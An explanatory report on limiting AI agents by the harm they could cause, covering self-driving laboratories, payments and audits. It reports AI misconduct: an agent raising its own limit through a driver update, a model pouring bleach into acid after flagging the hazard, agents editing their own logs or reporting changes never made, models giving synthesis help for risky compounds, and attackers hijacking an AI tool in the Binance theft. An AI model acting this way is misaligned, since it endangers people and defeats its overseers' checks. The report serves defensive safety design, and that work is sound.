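Unlike a driverless truck, which can spill only its cargo, a laboratory can make something more dangerous than anything delivered to it. Limits on its equipment and supplies therefore don't fully determine how much harm an AI system could do there.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The system repeatedly designs an experiment, makes the samples, tests them, and analyses the results to choose the next experiment. Engineers can place a limit at each stage between the model's proposed experiment and the robot's movement.

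| What happens | Where a limit can go |
|---|---|
| A researcher gives the model a goal | A list of approved samples, methods and budgets |
| The model chooses an experiment | A check on what the experiment would produce |
| The model writes commands, such as "move 20 microlitres from bottle A to well 3" | A fixed list of commands it may use |
| Software checks the commands | A simulation, or rules about what may be mixed |
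| A driver, the program that runs one instrument, turns each command into movement or heat | Maximum values in the driver, and interlocks outside it |
| An instrument measures the result, and the model starts again | A cap on the number of rounds |

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that simulates every block of commands before the hardware moves. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the command, and the agent stirred the trough with seven tips instead.

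The seven tips then caused an error that the simulation missed. Dye clung to their inner walls and washed off later, so they delivered about 40 percent too much, while the dry eighth tip delivered the right amount. The agent found the cause by running more experiments. These tests used only food colouring and water, so the mistake was harmless. With reactive chemicals, a mixture could pass a simulation that was 40 percent wrong about a quantity and then overheat.

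### Safe-SDL: encoding the allowed conditions

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026), a framework, describes the state of the whole laboratory as a list of numbers, x, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stock levels. Engineers write each limit as a function c(x) that must not rise above zero. For a vessel that must not exceed 100 °C, the function is T − 100, where T is the vessel's temperature in °C. Other limits can keep incompatible chemicals apart or keep a robot arm out of certain areas.

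A controller that acts only when the vessel reaches 100 °C acts too late, because the vessel may go on heating. Safe-SDL therefore uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. For the vessel, h is 100 − T, so the temperature may rise no faster than γ(100 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the vessel may heat by 5 degrees a minute at 50 °C, by 1 degree a minute at 90 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. If the model asks for 3 degrees a minute at 90 °C, the controller substitutes 1, the closest value allowed.

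This works only if the equipment is powerful enough. Once a reaction gives off more heat than the cooling system can remove, no available command satisfies the inequality. Safe-SDL therefore also checks each operation before it starts. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and compares the simulated result with the limits before letting the robot act. Afterwards, it confirms that the actual result matches the plan.

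In Safe-SDL's main example, an AI planner proposes to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the cooling system can handle.

*Safe-SDL* describes this as a real intervention but leaves deployment results to a later version, so it is unknown how many dangerous commands such a system would miss. It also suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. By the rule of three, 300 operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below 1 in 100. That may be low enough when the worst outcome is a broken flask, but not when an incident could release toxic gas.

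### PUDA: a fixed list of commands

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system, released in July, that lets an agent choose from a list of named commands. Each command does one thing, such as moving an arm to a position or dispensing a given volume. Engineers write and review the drivers that carry out the commands. Before sending a command, the software checks that it exists, that it has all its inputs, and that their values are within the allowed ranges.

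The agent can still adapt. For example, it can dispense a thick liquid, read the weight, and adjust the next volume until it reaches the target. But it can't rewrite a driver during an experiment. Between experiments, a coding agent may help change one, provided the new code passes review before anyone uses it. The review has to be careful, because an agent could raise its own limit by slipping a higher maximum temperature into an update.

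Ren and colleagues report that several laboratories have used PUDA, but give no safety results. They acknowledge that PUDA does not certify that the chemistry is safe. A command to dispense one millilitre is valid whether the bottle contains water or acid. PUDA can wait for a person's approval before riskier actions, such as heating a reactor, but each laboratory decides which actions need approval.

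*LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between AI agents and instruments, does grade operations by consequence.

| Grade | Type of operation | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop | Nothing |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and not hazardous | No special approval |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or uses up an irreplaceable sample | Approval, or a standing permission |
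| S3 | Hazardous, such as high pressure or a robot moving near people | A safety authority's signature, and confirmation that the interlocks are working |

Each signature authorizes a single run of one operation with exact settings. An agent with approval to heat a sample to 60 °C could not use that approval to heat the sample to 160 °C.

*LAP* acknowledges that it cannot prevent a safety officer from signing without reading, or a laboratory from grading a dangerous operation as S1 to save itself trouble. LAP also needs a separate coordinating program with access to the whole workflow to catch steps that are dangerous only in combination, such as dispensing bleach and then acid.

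### An agent inside an approved campaign

The best evidence that an agent can do useful laboratory work within such limits comes from an experiment at the University of Toronto. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (20 November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues had an agent look for the best way to make an organic dye. The agent suggested six oxidants, each in four different amounts. Chemists reviewed the plan and mixed the reactions by hand in 28 small wells, including four controls. The agent's job was to decide which wells to measure, and in what order, with an instrument that separates a sample's ingredients and identifies them by mass.

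Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the campaign's objective, measurement method, sample volume, permitted wells and maximum number of injections (measurements of one sample). The researcher also had to switch on the agent's ability to act. The agent then needed no approval for individual measurements. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

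The system gave the agent no way to approve its own campaign, choose a well outside the list, exceed the injection limit, take over an instrument that someone else was using, delete records, or edit the log of its own actions. It also never mixed chemicals.

The agent got usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and correctly flagged the other two as failed samples. It found that potassium permanganate worked far better than the other oxidants, the best of which produced only about 8 percent as much dye. A separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same result. But each combination had only one well, so the experiment provides little evidence of how repeatable the reactions are.

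The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

The researcher eventually asked for every well to be measured, so this run could not show whether the agent chose wells sensibly. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues therefore replayed the campaign 23 times using the stored data and different injection limits. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, saw a well's result only after choosing that well.

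| Injections allowed | Replays that found the best well | Chance of including it by picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. With 12 or more injections, it also ranked all six oxidants correctly every time. But in the one replay where it could measure all 28 wells, it went through them in sequence and didn't reach the best one until the 21st injection. The agent was still useful under a tight limit on injections, and the limit may have made it more selective.

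However, random picking is a weak baseline. The best well contained the largest amount of its oxidant, so anyone who began by measuring the largest amount of each oxidant would have found it within six injections. Liu and her colleagues did not compare the agent with such rules or with standard optimisation software. The replays therefore show that the agent can work within a tight limit, but not that a laboratory needs an agent for this job.

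The experiment shows much less about safety. Each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres, so at worst the agent could have wasted samples and machine time or damaged the instrument. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget during the physical run, so the run did not test those limits. A harder test would give the agent a reason to break them, as AISI's faulty prompt did when it made a task look unsolvable within the rules. Nobody tested the emergency stop either, and it would not have interrupted an injection already under way.

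One weakness in the run was that the limit could be changed without approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was entered directly in the database. This change was legitimate, but anyone who can edit that database record could change the limit the same way.

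None of the checks considered whether the chemistry was dangerous. The Toronto group suggests adding a hazard assessment before a researcher approves the campaign.

### Do models recognise laboratory hazards?

Current models often notice a hazard but carry on anyway. A laboratory could depend less on outside limits if models reliably noticed hazards and stopped. *SayDo* (November 2026) tested models both in single replies and while they controlled a simulated robot. Among the cases where a model acted unsafely, it had flagged the hazard beforehand in 90 percent of the single-reply cases and 55 percent of the robot cases. Claude Fable 5.2 had flagged the hazard in all but one of its unsafe cases.

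In one simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had instructions to pour bleach into acid. It noted that this would produce chlorine gas, called that "a genuine hazard worth flagging", and poured the bleach anyway. It then told the operator that this was exactly what it had been instructed to do.

A laboratory could have a separate program halt the robot whenever the model's output mentions a hazard. But in 32 percent of the unsafe robot cases, the output never mentioned one. The true gap between the two settings may be smaller, because the software that classified the robot cases was given less of the model's output. These percentages cover only cases that ended badly, so they don't measure how often models behave unsafely.

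Spotting hazards by sight is harder for AI models. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) showed models images of real laboratory scenes taken by a robot's cameras and asked them to find the dangers and plan a safe response. People with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100 for safety, while the best model in the main results, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7. In the more dangerous scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 33 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for people. Models often overlooked glassware and other transparent objects, which is a serious problem in a chemistry laboratory.

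All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting lesson is that written tests are a poor guide to safety. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 percent on Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2.

An alternative is to use ordinary software to apply laboratories' existing safety rules. *LabGuard* (2026) matches 203 written rules, from sources such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements, to checks that a program can run while a robot works. These checks do not rely on the model to stop itself, but they do require that someone has written the relevant rule and that the software has accurate information about what is in each bottle.

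### Harm from the equipment and harm from the product

All the limits so far mainly address harm from the equipment, such as a fire, a burst vessel or a toxic release. A smaller vessel or a lower maximum temperature reduces this harm, and people outside the building are often safe from it.

The other kind of harm comes from what the laboratory makes, such as a poison, an explosive or a virus. These products can do more harm than the apparatus could, because someone can carry them away and use them elsewhere.

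Suppose a laboratory may hold at most one gram of anything it makes. If the product is a common solvent, the worst outcome is a fire that burns out in seconds. If it is a poison that kills at one milligram, one gram contains 1,000 lethal doses, and if it kills at one microgram, one gram contains a million. Even a limit of one microgram would give little protection against something that multiplies, such as a virus.

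Temperature limits are no better, because many living things grow best at around body temperature and ordinary pressure. A laboratory could therefore make a dangerous organism without any instrument approaching its limit. LAP's grades have the same problem because they are assigned to what an instrument does. Moving a small volume of liquid between two wells looks routine, whatever the wells contain.

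To estimate the worst harm an AI system could cause in a laboratory, a company has to consider what the system could make with the available materials, equipment and suppliers, as well as what it could break.

### Screening materials, orders and protocols

Limits on the product have to depend on what it is. A laboratory can apply them in three places.

| What to screen | What it can stop | What it can miss |
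|---|---|---|
| Materials on the shelves | Use of anything not on an approved list | A harmful product made from ordinary ingredients |
| Orders to suppliers | Purchases of controlled chemicals or dangerous DNA sequences | Parts bought separately from several suppliers |
| Protocols, the planned steps of an experiment | Known routes to a dangerous product | A product that nobody has recognised as dangerous |

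*Safe-SDL* proposes an approved list of materials, enforced by software outside the model so that the list would hold even if somebody tricked the model into cooperating. Screening by a supplier is even more independent, because the supplier's staff and computers are beyond the agent's reach. But supplier screening does not help if the laboratory has its own machine for making DNA.

Delley and colleagues propose fixing this by extending their simulation, which already tracks what is in each well, to detect when a protocol would make new DNA or RNA. The software would then send the sequence to a screening service before the robot could start. They want the service to consider what a sequence does, as well as whether it resembles a known pathogen, because AI models can design working sequences that look unfamiliar. They have not yet built this.

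Laboratories cannot rely on models to refuse dangerous requests. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) tested 22 models on 100 compounds from risk groups and 200 reference compounds. The models explicitly refused to give operational help with 22.1 percent of the risky compounds and 6.1 percent of the reference compounds. They gave substantial help with about three-quarters of the risky ones.

Two of the more cautious models, both Gemini models, gave operational help in only 10 to 15 percent of responses, but they complied at least 95 percent of the time when asked for analogues, meaning compounds with a similar structure. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), which tested 13 models, similarly found that models able to tell well-known controlled substances from harmless ones may do poorly on unfamiliar analogues. This suggests that the models have partly memorised which names are forbidden. A list of banned chemicals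 can also miss unfamiliar analogues, so a list of allowed chemicals is safer, as it is for drone cargo.

AI systems in laboratories may also misidentify what they have made. Safe-SDL describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The experiment failed without injuring anyone, but a screening program that relied on the same instrument would have approved the wrong substance. A second type of measurement would have made the mistake less likely.

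### Biosafety levels: an older system of the same kind

Biologists have long matched precautions to the danger of what they handle. In the United States, a laboratory has one of four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical organisms | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Open benches and hand-washing |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that creates droplets |
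| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, and cabinets for all work with the microbe |
| 4 | Often fatal microbes, usually with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

Even an expert microbiologist with a spotless record may not grow the Marburg virus on an open bench. The required containment depends mainly on the organism and the procedure, and training is required too but doesn't replace containment. Similarly, the proposal for AI agents would limit even a good model's permissions according to the physical harm it could cause.

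Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents. An airlock protects the neighbours from a leak, but it does not stop an authorised person from deliberately taking a sample home. The United States therefore has separate security rules, including background checks, for the most dangerous microbes and toxins. An AI system that can send samples out of a laboratory, or order someone to collect them, would need security restrictions too.

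Choosing a biosafety level also requires knowing roughly what is in the tube before work begins. When a self-driving laboratory searches for new molecules or organisms, its operators may not know what they are until the laboratory has made them. One solution is to set the level by the most dangerous thing the laboratory could make, whatever its current task. The Toronto agent could only measure 28 wells that chemists had already filled, so it would belong at the bottom of this scale. An agent with a DNA synthesiser, an incubator and an open account with a supplier would belong near the top, even if it had only ever made dye.

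## How are AI agents limited when they move money?

Payments are the clearest test of limiting agents by the harm they could cause, because the owner of a bank account knows exactly how much an agent could take from it. The operators of a self-driving laboratory, by contrast, may not know the worst thing it could make. A bank can also enforce an exact cap with ordinary software that the agent cannot access. Two agents with the same cap can still pose different risks, because some payments are much easier to reverse than others.

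### Which payments can someone reverse?

The main differences in the United States are as follows.

| How the agent pays | What can happen after a fraud |
|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer can take the money back from the seller, typically for up to 120 days. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. |
| Bank wire | The transfer is final once the recipient's bank accepts it. The sender can ask for the money back, but usually cannot force the recipient to return it. |
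| Cryptocurrency | Nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer, but some companies that issue or hold tokens can freeze them. |

The law can limit what victims lose when a transfer can't be reversed. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick them into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

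A refund often only moves the loss to someone else. If a thief has already collected the laptop that an agent paid for, refunding the cardholder leaves the seller without the laptop or the money. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm its agent can do.

Recovering the money also depends on someone noticing the fraud in time. If an agent hides a card payment for three weeks, a customer who reads the monthly statement can still dispute it, but money sent by wire or cryptocurrency is probably gone by then. A company setting a consequence ceiling could reasonably assume it would recover some card payments, but it should count every dollar the agent can send by wire or cryptocurrency as lost.

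### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 per payment. It malfunctions and makes 60 payments a minute, and somebody stops it after 30 minutes. It could lose

$500 × 60 × 30 = $900,000

without once exceeding its limit. More generally, if c is the largest permitted payment, r is the number of payments a minute, t is the time in minutes until somebody stops the agent, and B is a cap on the total, the most it can lose is

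L = min(B, c × r × t)

| What the company changes | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $900,000 |
| Halves the limit per payment | $450,000 |
| Stops the agent after one minute | $30,000 |
| Allows only one payment a minute | $15,000 |
| Caps the total at $2,000 | $2,000 |

Only a cap on total spending still limits the loss if the agent pays faster than expected or nobody is watching. A limit on each payment is still useful because a thief would need many payments to steal a large sum, and a bank's fraud software may detect the pattern.

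A cap on an agent's total spending needs an accurate running total. If the bank updates the total every ten seconds, the agent can make ten $500 payments before the first update, losing $5,000 despite a $2,000 cap. The bank can prevent this by deducting each payment from the remaining allowance before approving it, as a prepaid card does. All copies of an agent also need to share one allowance.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

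In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through ordinary trading software, not AI, because nothing enforced a cap on its total position. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in a 2013 order.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On 1 August 2012, customer orders reactivated the old function on the eighth server.

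That function split a customer's order into smaller ones, and it originally had a cumulative cap that stopped it when the smaller orders added up to the full amount. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted them to another part of the software without retesting the function, so the server now kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too.

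Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the position would have reached $2 million in under a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. Reversing trades helped little, because the exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

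The SEC already had a rule against this. The market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. Some brokers had previously let customers' software trade directly without checking the orders first. The rule requires a broker to:

- reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset limit on credit or capital.
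- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.
- keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them.

The first requirement is a cumulative cap. The last requirement resembles the condition that an AI system must not be able to change its own limits, although the rule contains nothing about AI. A broker must check orders from a customer's AI agent just as it checks any other orders.

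The rule lets brokers choose the size of their own limits, so they can set them too high. A broker can also have a limit on record but nothing that stops an order, as Knight did even though it was subject to the rule. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, much less than its trading loss.

Warnings that people can dismiss are weaker limits. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling. The other $189 billion went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators criticised the bank for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

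### What does a user sign when an agent shops?

When someone buys a book online, the seller and the bank assume that the person who clicked "buy" wanted it. If an AI agent places the order, they need other proof that the user approved the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a user approve a purchase in two ways. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the seller signs the contents and price, and the user signs one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, they sign open mandates, which set conditions without naming a final basket. When the agent finds a match, it signs the final order with its own key and attaches the open mandates. The seller checks the goods against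 the conditions, and the user's digital wallet or a similar service checks the payment.

The user signs the conditions on a screen that no AI model controls, and ordinary software has to make all the checks. This is because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker. It assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Even if an attacker tricks the agent into a bad purchase, the conditions are supposed to keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded".

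A user can set several kinds of condition:

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total across repeated payments |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and optionally how many times |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive the money |
| Line items | Which goods the agent may buy, and how many |
| Expiry | When the mandate stops working |

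If the software checking a mandate finds a condition it does not recognise, it must refuse the purchase, which is a safe way to fail.

However, the specification does not require a budget. A user could sign a mandate that allows payments of up to $500 on demand, with no cap on their total or number, as in the $900,000 example. Each budget also covers only one mandate, so a user with five active mandates of $1,000 each has $5,000 at risk. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last an hour, but the runaway agent in the example needed only half an hour.

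A dishonest agent might also use one mandate more than once. Suppose a user authorises one pair of shoes for up to $200 from any of ten shops, and the agent orders a pair from each. Each shop sees a valid order and doesn't know about the other nine. The specification calls for the agent's provider to prevent this with ordinary software that guards the agent's signing key. Wallets and payment networks "may" reject the extra orders but don't have to. If the provider's safeguard failed and nobody else checked, the agent could spend $2,000. A company should count the $200 limit towards a consequence ceiling only if its wallet or payment network promises to reject the duplicates.

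The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives the limit as 100.50. Another example writes $200 as 20000. A program that read this figure as dollars would let the agent make payments of up to 100 times the intended limit. Developers can easily fix such a mistake, but they have to find it before an agent makes a payment that is too large.

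### The card networks' schemes

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in which AI agents pay with a token instead of the card number. The network can tie the token to a particular agent and cancel it without replacing the card. Visa also lets users set spending limits. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests to shops' websites so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown bots, but the signature doesn't prevent an approved agent from buying the wrong thing.

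The card industry is working on a shared way to record what the customer wanted. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has announced a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a payment look up what the customer had authorised, information that sellers, card issuers and networks do not routinely share with one another today.

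These protocols are not settled yet. AP2 reached version 0.2 in April 2026, according to the payments company Eco, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in online, is taking over work on the specification. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects several protocols to coexist, with no single winner. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that the two card companies and Ant International, an Asian payments company, are trying to make their protocols work together. Until they do, a budget that a user sets in one system won't limit spending in the others.

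### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, and it buys them for the wrong night. The price is within the limit and the signatures are valid, so this is not fraud in the usual sense.

Under AP2, the outcome would probably depend on what the user signed. If the mandate specified the right night, the seller should have refused the order, and the signed records would help the user prove it. The user would have a much weaker case if the mandate specified only "two tickets". But AP2 only supplies evidence; it leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss and does not set out a procedure for disputes.

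Existing consumer law may not help either. US rules on bank accounts and debit cards generally treat a payment as authorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules were written with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to software, so a user who gives an agent a debit card number can't be sure the bank will refund the agent's mistakes. A separate account with $200 in it is safer because the limit on losses doesn't depend on winning a dispute.

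### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) details the preliminary findings that the exchange published on 3 November.

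1. In June, an engineer trying to set up an AI coding assistant installed a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. In September, a fake recruiter interviewed a second engineer by video and set a programming task. The files for the task contained malicious software.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to reach the working environments of two more engineers. There they found a credential that let them install software on Binance's systems.
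4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to install a malicious program that could reach the service that signs Binance's transactions.

They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then bitcoin, ether and other currencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the thefts continued for almost four hours. The attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network that lets an account delegate its powers to a program. Those programs could move money without going through Binance's withdrawal system, so Binance had to develop a procedure for revoking their powers.

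Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that control the money. The attackers did not need to steal the keys because they could get the signing service to use them, which is a very large-scale example of the confused deputy problem.

Which limits would have helped?

| Limit | Probable effect on the theft |
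|---|---|
| Less money in wallets connected to the internet | Reduces the most that anyone could steal |
| A cap on the total, inside the signing service | Greatly reduces the loss, if the cap also covers delegated powers |
| A second engineer's approval before anyone installs software | Blocks the attack, unless the attackers control that engineer's computer too |
| Narrower access for the AI tool | Closes one route between the engineers |
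| A limit on each transfer | Makes the attackers send more transfers |
| A faster halt to withdrawals | Saves some of the money, but does not stop the delegated transfers |

The cap would have to be in the signing service because the attackers bypassed the checks further away from signing. The cap would also need a rule for delegation. Signing over an account's powers moves no money at that moment, so a cap based only on amounts would count it as a payment of zero. The service should either refuse such requests or treat each one as spending the whole balance.

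Keeping less money online is the most dependable of these limits, because it works even if attackers control every computer in the building. An exchange can keep most of its currency in cold wallets, whose keys are on devices with no internet connection, but customers may then have to wait for their money on a busy day. A list of approved recipients works well for a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but it is less practical for an exchange whose customers can withdraw to any address.

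The AI tool's contribution is harder to judge. Tampered downloads and fake interviews can work without it, and the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have found another way to the credential. Still, a tool that can move from one engineer's environment to another's lets an intruder do the same. Training the model to behave better might not have helped, since requests from a hijacked computer can look like an engineer's ordinary work. A limit on what the tool could access would have applied no matter who was using it.

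Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, some 45 percent of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. That is a large share for payments that nobody can cancel, but it depended on outside companies acting quickly, and Binance could not have counted on it beforehand. Frozen money also still has to be returned. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and, by 31 October, had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets.

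### What does not carry over to physical harm

Binance could replace stolen bitcoin with other bitcoin within two days, and its customers may never notice, but a worker who loses a hand cannot get an equivalent replacement. Compensation helps the worker live with the injury but does not reverse it, so a company cannot subtract the insurance payment from the harm as it might subtract a card refund from a loss.

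Injuries are also hard to price, whereas the value of a $500 payment is not open to argument. The FAA used $3 million per casualty for rocket launches, while its parent, the US Department of Transportation, values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. Part of the gap arises because casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths.

A cap on physical harm is also less exact than a cap on spending. Ten payments of $50 always add up to $500, but ten small changes to a reactor may do nothing until the last one causes an explosion. A bank can also refuse a payment without changing the account, whereas if a controller rejects a command to a hot reactor, the reactor may keep getting hotter.

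A spending cap limits how much the payer can lose but doesn't restrict what the agent can buy. An agent with $500 could order a dangerous chemical or hire someone to open a valve. Restricting such an agent to a list of permitted goods and sellers does more to prevent injuries than lowering its cap.

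## How can outsiders check that the limits hold?

Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, so an insurer or regulator who read only the firm's paperwork would have found nothing wrong. To check that a limit on an AI agent holds, an outside auditor has to establish which actuators the agent can reach, what consequence ceiling its owner claims, whether the limits that enforce that ceiling work when triggered, and what has changed since the last check.

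| What the auditor needs to know | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | The owner's list of permissions, compared with the credentials actually issued | The agent may also use a person's login |
| What ceiling the owner claims | The written estimate and its assumptions | The assumptions may describe last year's equipment |
| Whether the limits work | Forbidden test commands and proof tests | The tests may be easier than real conditions |
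| What has changed | Records of every widened permission, and logs the agent cannot alter | Someone may make a change without recording it |

### Comparing the paperwork with the equipment

The owner's list of permissions shows what someone meant to grant, so the auditor also needs a list from the system that issues credentials. Ideally, the auditor would get a third list from the equipment, because many controllers keep their own record of the accounts they accept. Any access that appears on these lists but not on the owner's needs an explanation.

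Many owners would struggle to produce even the first list. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, 54 percent of organisations reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned AI agents. Only 15 percent said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

To test the limits, the auditor logs in as the agent and sends commands that the limits should block. The auditor should choose the commands, since the owner's engineers will tend to test the cases they designed for. Some should go just past a limit, some should be acceptable alone but exceed a budget together, and some should be attempts to change the limit itself. A software gate will usually respond the same way to the same command, so sending 30 different commands is a better test than sending one command 30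 times. Repeating the same test is useful for a valve, because it can stick at random.

If the limit fails during a test, the test could cause the accident the limit was meant to prevent. The auditor therefore needs a harmless substitute, such as water in place of acid.

The auditor also can't rely on a log that the agent writes. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity, and some of Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made. The equipment should write the log itself, to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous fingerprint:

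hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing one old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the owner should send the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day. The auditor can use it to check that nobody has since rewritten the earlier entries, but not that those entries were true in the first place.

Logs are also less useful if agents and people share accounts. The main finding of another survey is the title of the Cloud Security Alliance's report, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. The survey drew 228 responses in January 2026, and Aembit, which sells access controls, paid for it.

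### Proof tests

A safety device may sit idle for years, so nobody notices when it breaks. Process plants look for such faults with proof tests, in which technicians trigger the device at regular intervals.

Suppose an interlock breaks at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart. The chance that it breaks between two tests is about λT. On average the fault stays hidden for half the interval, so the interlock's chance of failing when needed is about

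λT / 2

The reactor interlock in the earlier example could fail at most 2 times in 1,000. If it breaks once in 250 years on average, λ is 0.004 per year.

| Time between tests | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 year | 2 in 1,000 |
| 2 years | 4 in 1,000 |
| 5 years | 10 in 1,000 |

An owner who skips tests for five years has five times the accident rate that the calculation allowed, even though the interlock has not changed. An auditor should ask for the dates of the tests as well as the results.

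The test also has to cover the whole device. If technicians send a false temperature signal but never check that the valve closes, they will miss a stuck valve. Suppose yearly tests find 90 percent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the interlock after 20 years. The chance of failure is then

0.9 × 0.004 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.004 × 20/2 ≈ 0.006

This is about three times the permitted figure. Technicians can also spoil the test by cleaning and exercising the valve beforehand, because a valve that would have stuck in an emergency will then pass. They should record how the valve behaves before they clean or exercise it.

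### An audit of one warehouse robot

Suppose an AI agent directs a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse and weighs 600 kilograms fully loaded. (The figures are invented.) The robot's owner claims that the worst it could do is bruise someone, because a scanner applies the brakes whenever anything comes within a metre and a locked door keeps the robot away from the loading dock, where the floor drops 1.2 metres to the truck lane.

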